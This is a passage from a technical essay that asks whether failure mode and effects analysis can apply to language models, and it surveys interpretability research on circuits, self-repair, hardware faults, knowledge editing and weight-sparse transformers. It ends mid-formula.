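Circuit-finding methods might miss errors because the examples they use contain so few. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where Google's Gemma 2 2B answered 38% of the examples used to find the circuit incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still reproduced only 54.4% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 80.3% of its right ones. On IOI, they also ran ACDC with half of the total weight on errors. The share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but the share of right answers reproduced fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the error rate of the test sentences, that would mean losing about 31 right answers for each additional error reproduced.

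Near ties are a more serious alternative explanation. Models tend to make errors when two answers have similar scores, and any approximation can then change which answer scores higher. Suppose the model scores the wrong name 0.2 above the right one, and the circuit's approximation error shifts the difference by 0.3 towards the right one. The circuit gets the sentence right, but we learn little from this about where the model's error came from.

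To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with right answers that the model had chosen by about the same margin. They found partners for 805 of the 884 IOI errors. In these pairs, the hand-found circuit still matched 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors, so near ties explain very little of the gap between the two rates. The circuit favours the right name, and the parts of the model it leaves out must sometimes favour the wrong one.

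Near ties explain much more on the science questions. A circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama 3.1 8B matched 80.0% of all right answers, 54.9% of the errors and only 46.7% of the right answers with a narrow margin. For Gemma 2 2B on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained at several circuit sizes. The IOI result, though strong evidence about IOI, is therefore weaker evidence about circuits in general.

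### Restoring the missing heads

If the circuit leaves out whatever causes the errors, adding the missing parts should make it reproduce the errors. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the hand-found circuit, each one head at one position in the sentence, and chose 63. They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of these errors (14.2%), and the extended circuit reproduced 169 (75.1%). Agreement with the model on sentences it got right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%, although a further check on 5,200 sentences showed a drop about twice as large.

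The choice of heads mattered. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Simply shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced 20%.

Zhang and colleagues then traced the 137 newly reproduced errors. One example is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Courtney". The restored heads carry information about the object, here the bone, which changes how the S-inhibition heads process the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads then send a different signal to the name movers, which copy the wrong name. When the researchers fed only this altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 sentences. When they replaced the information from the object word with information from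 the word "snack", the extended circuit gave the right answer on 107. The researchers don't know what about a bone causes the error.

Five heads in the first layer also contribute to the errors by altering how the network represents the correct name. As a result, the name movers retrieve that name less and the negative name movers retrieve it more. This change alone caused the error on 35 of the 137 sentences.

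An analyst could write a good worksheet row from this. The item is the S-inhibition heads, the failure mode is a wrong signal after certain object words, the next effect is that the name movers attend to the giver, and the end effect is the wrong name. The row also shows where a monitor could go. Whether this finding supports localization depends on what counts as the origin of a failure. Most of the traced errors pass through four heads, which certainly count as "a few units". But those heads are responding to inputs from elsewhere, and the researchers had to enlarge the circuit from 26 nodes to 89 to include those inputs. A single error may need only a few of the 63 added nodes, so the larger circuit doesn't refute the premise of localization. Still, 56 of the 225 errors remain unexplained, even in a small model from 2019 and on the task that researchers have studied most.

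### Starting from the failures

Researchers can also collect failures first and then look for internal units associated with them. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this for indirect object identification (IOI) with a sparse autoencoder. They compared 24,576 features between GPT-2 small's successes and failures on 300 sentences. They counted any first word other than the receiver's name as a failure, so the model failed on 20% of the sentences, far more than when it only has to choose between two names.

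One feature stood out because its average activation was 56 times higher on failures. It was labeled as relating to cryptographic keys, and it was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that object and on 19 of the other 255. This suggests an obvious row for the worksheet, in which an encryption feature is spuriously active for ordinary keys and causes the model to fail.

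The row is probably wrong. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, the number of correct answers on the 45 sentences fell from three to two. They repeated the audit with four other random samples. The model failed on at least 75% of the sentences with keys in every sample, but a different feature ranked first each time. A classifier using the model's raw activations predicted failure as well as one using the 100 best features.

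The experiment removed only one feature at one layer, so a group of features or an earlier layer could still be responsible. The finding that held up was about the input, and anyone could have discovered it by counting failures for each object. Some of the failures may not be mistakes, since "gave the keys to the police" is an acceptable sentence.

The failures that matter in current products are more complicated. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that uses live websites. At each step, the agent has to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

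Aghzal and colleagues looked for the components responsible for an agent's hallucinations by disturbing components one at a time. Amplifying one MLP layer tenfold made the agent produce invalid actions, but these were strings of nonsense, while its natural hallucinations are plausible names such as "Search make, model, or keyword". This injected fault fails the matching condition of Craver and colleagues because it isn't the kind that occurs in normal operation. The best combination of changes they found, strengthening the attention heads in one layer and weakening three MLP layers, corrected 8.9% of the hallucinations and broke 2.4% of the valid actions.

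A linear probe did much better. It ranked a random hallucination above a random valid action 80% of the time, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the agent had written anything. Pushing the activations along a similar probe's direction when the agent starts to name the page element corrected 85% of hallucinations and broke 7% of valid actions.

Steering can override a fault without identifying its source, just as software could correct the millivolt reader's output for a drifted resistor without anyone knowing which resistor had drifted. That direction may therefore not be the faulty part. It also lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a data format, to numbered lines, so it was partly tied to the format. The features from a ready-made SAE that best separated hallucinations from valid actions had no clear connection to the problem.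 That SAE was trained on ordinary text, and one trained on agents' activity might do better.

The source of the agent's decisions also varied. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element. When the researchers corrupted the list of actions in those steps, the agent could recover the element from its own history. An analyst who tested only the other half would conclude that every choice came from the list.

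### Errors that show in the shape of a graph

An attribution graph might show that a computation has gone wrong even when no one can identify which part failed. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, a study from Meta. They replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step of its written reasoning. They then reduced each graph to statistics such as the number of active features, the strength of their activations and the density of connections, and trained a classifier on these statistics to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

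| Task | Steps that are wrong | Wrong step ranked above right step | Best other method | Right steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
| True/false expressions | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors that the simpler methods miss, but the classifier raises too many false alarms to be practical. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues also say that the method takes too much computation to serve as a practical checker. A classifier trained on arithmetic did little better than chance on word problems, so errors in different tasks seem to leave different traces in the graphs. The labels for the word problems came from another language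 model. On a sample of the other two tasks, that model agreed with human annotators on 84% of steps, but this is weaker evidence of accurate labeling when so few steps are wrong.

The statistics don't locate a fault, but Zhao and colleagues used them to find one in each of two examples. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14, then multiplied by 7 too soon and got 98. The classifier flagged the step, mainly because of an unusually strong activation late in the network, and the researchers used the graph to trace the error to a single feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected the error in the second example by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

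This is the kind of localization an FMEA needs. The item is one feature, and its failure mode, operating too early, is on the Department of Defense's list. This case and that of the invented Karpathy paper show that some failures can be traced to a few units. Neither study measured how often such tracing works, and the researchers present their repairs as a proof of concept.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

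Even a successful repair may not show where a fault lies, because a change somewhere else might have worked too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of non-identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these circuits could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.

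A circuit can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when either is on, and 2 when both are on. With a threshold of 0.5 the neuron computes "or", and with a threshold of 1.5 it computes "and". If a fault raises its activation from 1 to 1.6 when only one input is on, an analyst who calls it an "and" neuron records a spurious activation, while one who calls it an "or" neuron records no failure.

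The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. It shrank when a network had to compute several functions at once, at least for up to four functions, which is some reason to hope that language models are less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that these networks are far from a transformer trained on text.

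Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Each circuit, run on its own, chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point, the circuits had about 987 edges each, and just 20 edges appeared in all of them.

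Part of this ambiguity comes from using too weak a criterion for what counts as a circuit. The two least similar IOI circuits found by Edge Pruning shared 6% of their combined edges when circuits were required only to get the task right, and 34% when they were required to match the model's whole output. In most of their tests, Chen and colleagues also set all the removed connections to zero, which can produce unnatural behaviour.

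Their smallest circuit has three edges, running from the input through the first MLP layer and a single attention head to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues classed this head as a negative name mover. Without other heads to direct its attention, it probably lowers the score of every name in the sentence, and lowers the repeated name's score twice. This produces the right answer, but the full model normally produces it in a different way.

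Two analysts could therefore disagree about an error, with one blaming an edge in a circuit and the other having a circuit that performs just as well without that edge. They can settle some of these disputes by intervening on the full model, but not all. Goodfire had shown that removing a group of 18 neurons made a Qwen model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs and whether different neurons would also work. The main experiment uses questions that combine two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Small models often stop after the first fact and answer "France".

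Yavuz induced this mistake in three small models by copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question about the first fact alone. This made the model prefer the halfway answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the mistake. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases in which the model's confidence in the right answer had been relatively low, but only 4 of the 13 in which it had been high. Yavuz chose the dividing line between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. If it holds, the answers most likely to go wrong are also the ones whose errors are hardest to trace to particular neurons.

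Another experiment by Yavuz shows that ablation can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a model answering questions about capitals reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standards, the group was part of the mechanism. But replacing its activations with those from other questions about capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal and showed no sign of holding information about any particular capital.

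Some sets of parts are not replaceable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for telling living things from objects and reports that disabling the 20 most important edges reduced faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. A small set of edges can be essential as a group even when each edge is dispensable on its own. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of their three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, but when they removed any two, it fell to about 31%. An FMEA limited to single failures would therefore rate all three edges harmless.

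Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Any of these explanations would be enough for an engineer who wants to stop a particular error, since any repair that works will do. But they are inadequate for failure statistics like those in FMD-91, because analysts could attribute the same wrong answer to several different sets of neurons.

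## Tracing the effect of one faulty unit

An analyst can fill in the effect columns for the millivolt reader's resistors from the gain formula, without building anything. The traceability premise requires that an analyst can do the same for a network's internal units. When the calculation is too difficult, engineers use fault injection, deliberately breaking a part and recording what happens. Ablation is the equivalent for neural networks. It is much easier than bench work because a researcher can disable a unit, restore it and repeat the test on exactly the same input.

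A unit can go wrong in two ways, and they need separate analyses. The computer running the network can malfunction, so that a neuron no longer produces the value its weights prescribe. A feature can also take the wrong value for the input even though the computer works correctly, as the known-answer features did when Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a paper by Karpathy.

### When the hardware fails

Radiation, voltage noise and ageing can flip bits in a chip. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) warns that such errors can make a language model incoherent or stop it abruptly. The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit gives 0.504, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

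According to *ReaLM* (2025), permanent hardware faults are fairly easy to detect and error-correcting memory handles faults in stored data, so the remaining problem is brief errors in the arithmetic. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces a tool for injecting faults at chosen points in a language model's computation. It reports that one flipped bit can spread and change the answer, and that a model's resilience depends on the task, so results from one task may not hold for another.

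For simple networks, an analyst can calculate how much damage is tolerable. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, consider a crashed neuron, which outputs zero, and a Byzantine neuron, which can output anything. Suppose a network has one layer of neurons with outputs between 0 and 1, its result is always within ε′ of the correct value, and the application can tolerate an error of ε. The network can then lose any N neurons as long as

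N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

where w is the largest weight from a neuron to the output. If the network is accurate to 0.02, the application tolerates 0.10 and w is 0.01, any eight neurons can crash. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the neurons with the largest weights crash on an input that would have activated them fully.

An FMEA needs this kind of tracing, but it doesn't extend easily to language models. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also prove that no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron if there is no limit on the value it can send, and a transformer's MLP neurons have no upper limit on their outputs. A transformer rescales the residual stream before using it, which keeps the output finite, but a large enough value would still make everything else in the stream negligible. A bound on the size of the error is also less useful for text than for a controller, since the analyst needs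 to know what text the model would produce instead.

Random crashes are harder to analyse. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) proves that even approximating the average error is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. The paper does give a way to estimate it when crashes are rare and neighbouring neurons do similar things. Spreading the computation over more neurons reduces the variance of the error. If each neuron crashes with probability p, the variance is p/n when the output is an average over n neurons, but p when the output depends on a single neuron.

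In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight from a language model with billions of them can destroy its ability to generate text. The removal raised perplexity about a thousandfold (perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between).

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting the published super weights to zero raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in all five models tested. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Yet the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so an analyst who measured the end effect with that test would have greatly underestimated the fault's severity.

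In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by size, and removing them had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because the original researchers looked for the unusually large activations that a super weight causes rather than for large weights. These activations are easy to find. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activations in all 1,000 passages tested. An analyst could therefore give each such weight a worksheet row with the highest severity and recommend protected memory or a checksum. These rows would improve the worksheet for the computer, but they would not explain mistakes a model makes on working hardware.

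### Parts that make up for each other

To trace a faulty unit's effect, researchers change its activation and measure the change in the answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The unit's direct effect is what it adds to the logit with everything else held fixed. Its total effect also includes how later parts of the model respond. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating the head might lower the logit by only 0.2 because later parts make up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. An analyst who filled in the FMEA worksheet from the ablation alone would understate what the head normally contributes.

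In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from another attention layer contributing more than usual, which they named the hydra effect.

The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to that logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no backup component has replaced the head.

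Some self-repair comes from arithmetic that researchers often ignore. A transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S, which depends on the stream's size, before it computes the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. In a head's last-layer ablation, with no later parts to respond, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect

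If the logit was 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss of the head's 0.5 contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

They also found that self-repair on ordinary text varies greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensates and does better without the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, they listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, and no neuron was on the list for more than 16% of the tokens.

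Hardware has backups too, but engineers know about them in advance. If an aircraft has a second hydraulic pump, the drawings show what it can supply and what switches it on, and the analyst enters it in the column for safety devices. In a network, a backup may become visible only after someone removes the part it replaces, and it may also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup response grew with each removal, but another form of compensation, in which heads that suppress copied words suppressed them less, was almost exhausted by the tenth. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not trigger the backup response, so an analyst who followed those connections would not have predicted it.

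### Whether the compensation is predictable

Removing a unit is a crude test, since a faulty feature is more likely to be somewhat too weak than to vanish. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the size of the fault. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two core neurons in each that accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then set the signal λ in these neurons to different levels, where 1 is normal, 0 carries no information about the verdict, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. Within this range, a later unit's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

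E(λ) = own + γλ

For instance, if own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the unit contributes −1.0 in normal operation, 0.5 when the core signal is gone and 2.0 when it is reversed. γ is the same in all three cases, although the unit looks like a backup that switches on. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core. Lines fitted at three levels predicted the contributions at two levels in between fairly well.

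This is the best evidence for the traceability premise, because an analyst could use γ in a worksheet like the gain of an amplifier. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict γ without running the model. It tended to be larger when a unit's input weights better matched the core neuron's output direction, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But this measure doesn't give the sign of γ, so an analyst could predict that a later unit will respond strongly without knowing whether it will reduce the fault or make it worse. The linear relationship also fails for larger disturbances.

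The study presents this law as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. The evidence is good for true-or-false questions and for units chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth, but the study has not shown that the same law explains the variation on ordinary text.

Later layers also change signals without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. They calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input. The layer removes the change entirely in some directions and enlarges it by about half in others. The analyst would have to calculate these directions for each token.

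The two families without this pattern are GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. Since much of what researchers know about circuits comes from GPT-2, an analyst shouldn't assume that faults spread the same way in newer models.

### What an attribution graph leaves out of an effect

The edges of an attribution graph describe how one output arose. They don't show what the output would be if a feature had a different value, so they can't be used directly as entries in the effect columns.

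One reason is that features have thresholds. In the earlier example, a feature's inputs added up to 2.0. If the source that supplied 1.2 of that total fails, subtraction predicts that the feature drops to 0.8. But if the feature activates only at 1.5 or above, it drops to zero, and everything that depends on it changes too. A fault can also push an inactive feature over its threshold, and the graph has no node for that feature.

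Because the graph holds attention fixed, it also misses effects that spread by changing where a head attends. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a token that supplies a signal of 2, and the rest to a token that supplies nothing, so it passes on 1.6. If a faulty feature makes the first token look less relevant and the head's attention to it falls to 30%, the head passes on 0.6. The graph keeps attention at 80%, so it would still predict 1.6. If a feature affects only where a head attends, the graph shows no effect through that head.

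Researchers also freeze the rescaling factors and the reconstruction errors, so the graph omits the self-repair that comes from rescaling and any effect of a fault on the errors. They can recover these effects by changing the feature in the original model and running it again. They can then use the graph to choose which faults to inject and fill in the effect column from the results of the experiment.

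### Finding a fact and changing it

FMEA worksheets often include a corrective action. If researchers could trace a wrong answer to where the model stores a fact, that should be a good place to make the repair. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact with causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added noise to the name until the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. They also used an editing method called ROME at different layers to replace each fact with a false one.

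Tracing did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Editing succeeded more than 96% of the time, on average, at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report that the finding held for other editing methods, models and measures of success. When they changed the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing results and editing success were related, but ignoring the tracing result and editing an early or middle layer still worked better.

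*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that some ways of locating facts are more useful for editing than others. Components with a large direct effect on the answer are easy to find, but they often only convert a fact into the required output format. If an engineer edits them, the model may still produce the old fact when someone asks in another format, and further training can restore it. Edits where the model first looks up the fact were more robust.

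This answers part of the objection, since a repair is of little use if it fails when the question changes. It also means an analyst who ranks units by direct effect could recommend correcting the wrong one. Neither study shows that the original fault was in a particular location just because a change there can alter the answer.

### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

These difficulties may remain even when researchers know a network's parts and connections well. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a system they already understood completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. Their simulation of all 3,510 transistors was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

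In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated processor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each mattered to only one or two games, so a researcher who knew nothing about processors might wrongly conclude that some of them were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

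Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and removing one makes a game fail if the game happens to need that transistor's operation. The finding would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

An FMEA table built from the experiment would correctly list which of the three tested games each failed transistor stops, so a defender of FMEA could call the experiment a success. But people use a language model for tasks that no analyst has tried, and an entry of "no effect" may only mean that none of the test prompts depended on the unit.

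Engineers can predict how a broken transistor will affect a new program because they know which transistors form a logic gate, which gates form an adder and which instructions use the adder. They can therefore trace the fault one level at a time, as the Department of Defense's procedure requires. They could not do this from the wiring diagram alone. For a neural network, researchers have the individual connections but usually lack the levels in between. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. This is a reason to test a network on a narrow task, such as name completion, rather than on general text, although the results then apply only to that task.

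### Two deviations at once

So far each test has involved one fault, but real errors may need several. A dictionary of 100,000 features has

100,000 × 99,999 / 2 = 4,999,950,000

pairs. If each feature can fail in the five ways listed earlier, there are 25 combinations per pair, or about 125 billion tests. At 1,000 tests a second, they would take four years for a single prompt. There are also about 167 trillion groups of three features.

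These tests are needed because the effects of faults don't simply add up. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015) warn in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* that faults in a neural network interact in unpredictable ways. A network can also tolerate a number of faults and then fail abruptly at a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues found such an interaction in the models that had two core neurons. When they weakened both neurons slightly, later units responded by more than the sum of their responses to weakening either one alone. When they weakened only one, the other still carried part of the signal.

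An analyst can shorten the list of feature pairs by testing only features that are active on the same token. If 64 features are active, they form 2,016 pairs, which is manageable. But this leaves out every feature that should have been active and was not, and the pairs change from one token to the next.

Another option is to remove the parts already known to matter and then test the rest again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether this finds the eight known backup name movers in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. When researchers rank heads by ablating them one at a time in the intact model, a random backup ranks above a random other head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the three main name movers removed first, the figure is 94%. This takes one test for each of the 141 remaining heads, compared with 10,296 tests to cover every pair of heads in the model. However,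 it relies on earlier researchers having identified the main name movers. For most behaviours of a large model, an analyst would have to find the main parts first, using the same single ablations that self-repair makes unreliable.

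## Training or re-describing networks so that they have separable parts

Developers trained nearly all the networks discussed so far to perform well, with no requirement that they have parts anyone could list. Engineers can redesign a product that is too tangled to analyse, and researchers can do the same with networks. Examples include Cammarata's image model with legible neurons and the SAE that Ladner and Althoff retrained to limit its worst errors. Some researchers go further, either by training networks with very few connections or by dividing up a network's weights in a new way without changing the network. Others have proposed a formal test of whether a division into parts is good enough.

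### Networks with almost no connections

In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer entries as training went on, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

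Deleting the small weights of an ordinary model would not give it separable parts. A 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that helpful and harmful connections in a trained transformer occur at every size, so keeping only the largest connections can remove important circuits.

To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

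The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type from the second. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine that the circuit uses. Worksheet rows are easy to write from this description. For instance, if the second neuron has the wrong sign, the model closes the string with the wrong mark.

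Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head compares this average with a threshold. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.06. In a text of 20 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket gives 0.05 and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model closes it with only one bracket.

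Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made it too. The researchers could also make the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting stray open brackets in a comment before the list.

This is stronger support for traceability than anything in the previous section, because the researchers worked out a new failure from the parts and their connections. It is also a counterexample to localization. The detector detects brackets, the first head averages and the second applies its threshold, so every part works correctly and the design is at fault, as it was in the Mars Polar Lander. An analyst who asked how each unit in the circuit could deviate would not list this failure, which the researchers found by understanding the model's method.

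### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because their scattered weights don't suit the fastest units on a chip. On an H100, those units multiply solid blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip does only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

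The circuits are also less tidy on harder tasks. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and supporting units that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217. The researchers chose tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

One way around the compute requirement is to use a sparse model as a stand-in for an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model's activations and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. Each bridge works like an SAE, though, so the worksheet omits whatever the bridge fails to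 translate, and the coverage problem returns. The researchers suggest training these stand-ins on narrow subjects such as refusal or deception, which would take less compute.

Later work supports some of these claims and casts doubt on others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post that replicates OpenAI's main results, presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fail a stricter test, which sets the units outside the circuit to their values on other texts instead of their averages. Fixing a unit at its average hides any part of the task that depends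 on the unit's variation.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that the choice of method also matters. It uses models of about 416 million parameters that predict steps in computer-checked proofs, with three random seeds at each of five levels of sparsity. Even the sparsest models keep one weight in ten, or about 42 million weights.

For small models, sparse training makes the existence and traceability of separable parts much more plausible. Coverage is easy in one sense, because the items are the model's own units and the analyst doesn't need a dictionary to identify them, but a circuit for one task still leaves out most of the model. Sparsity does not guarantee that two training runs produce the same units, or that failures start in single units.

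### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained network and divides its weights into components that add up to the original. An SAE, by contrast, divides up activations. The five-feature toy network described earlier shows the difference. Its matrix W has five columns, one for each feature, and is the sum of five matrices that each keep one column and have zeros elsewhere:

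W = W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + W₄ + W₅

When only feature 1 is active, removing the other four matrices leaves h = Wx unchanged. So the weights can be separated by feature even though the features' directions in the pentagon overlap.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It trains the components to sum to the network, estimates which ones matter most on each input, and requires those few to reproduce the output. Every component is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a version that is less computationally demanding and less sensitive to its settings. This version uses smaller subcomponents, trains a second network to predict which ones are needed for each input, and checks the prediction by randomly weakening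 the others.

These methods recover the known mechanisms of toy models, including mechanisms in superposition and multidimensional ones, such as the circular arrangement of weekdays. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to a toy transformer and to one layer of GPT-2 small.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed every weight matrix of a small language model except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. They write each matrix as

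W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

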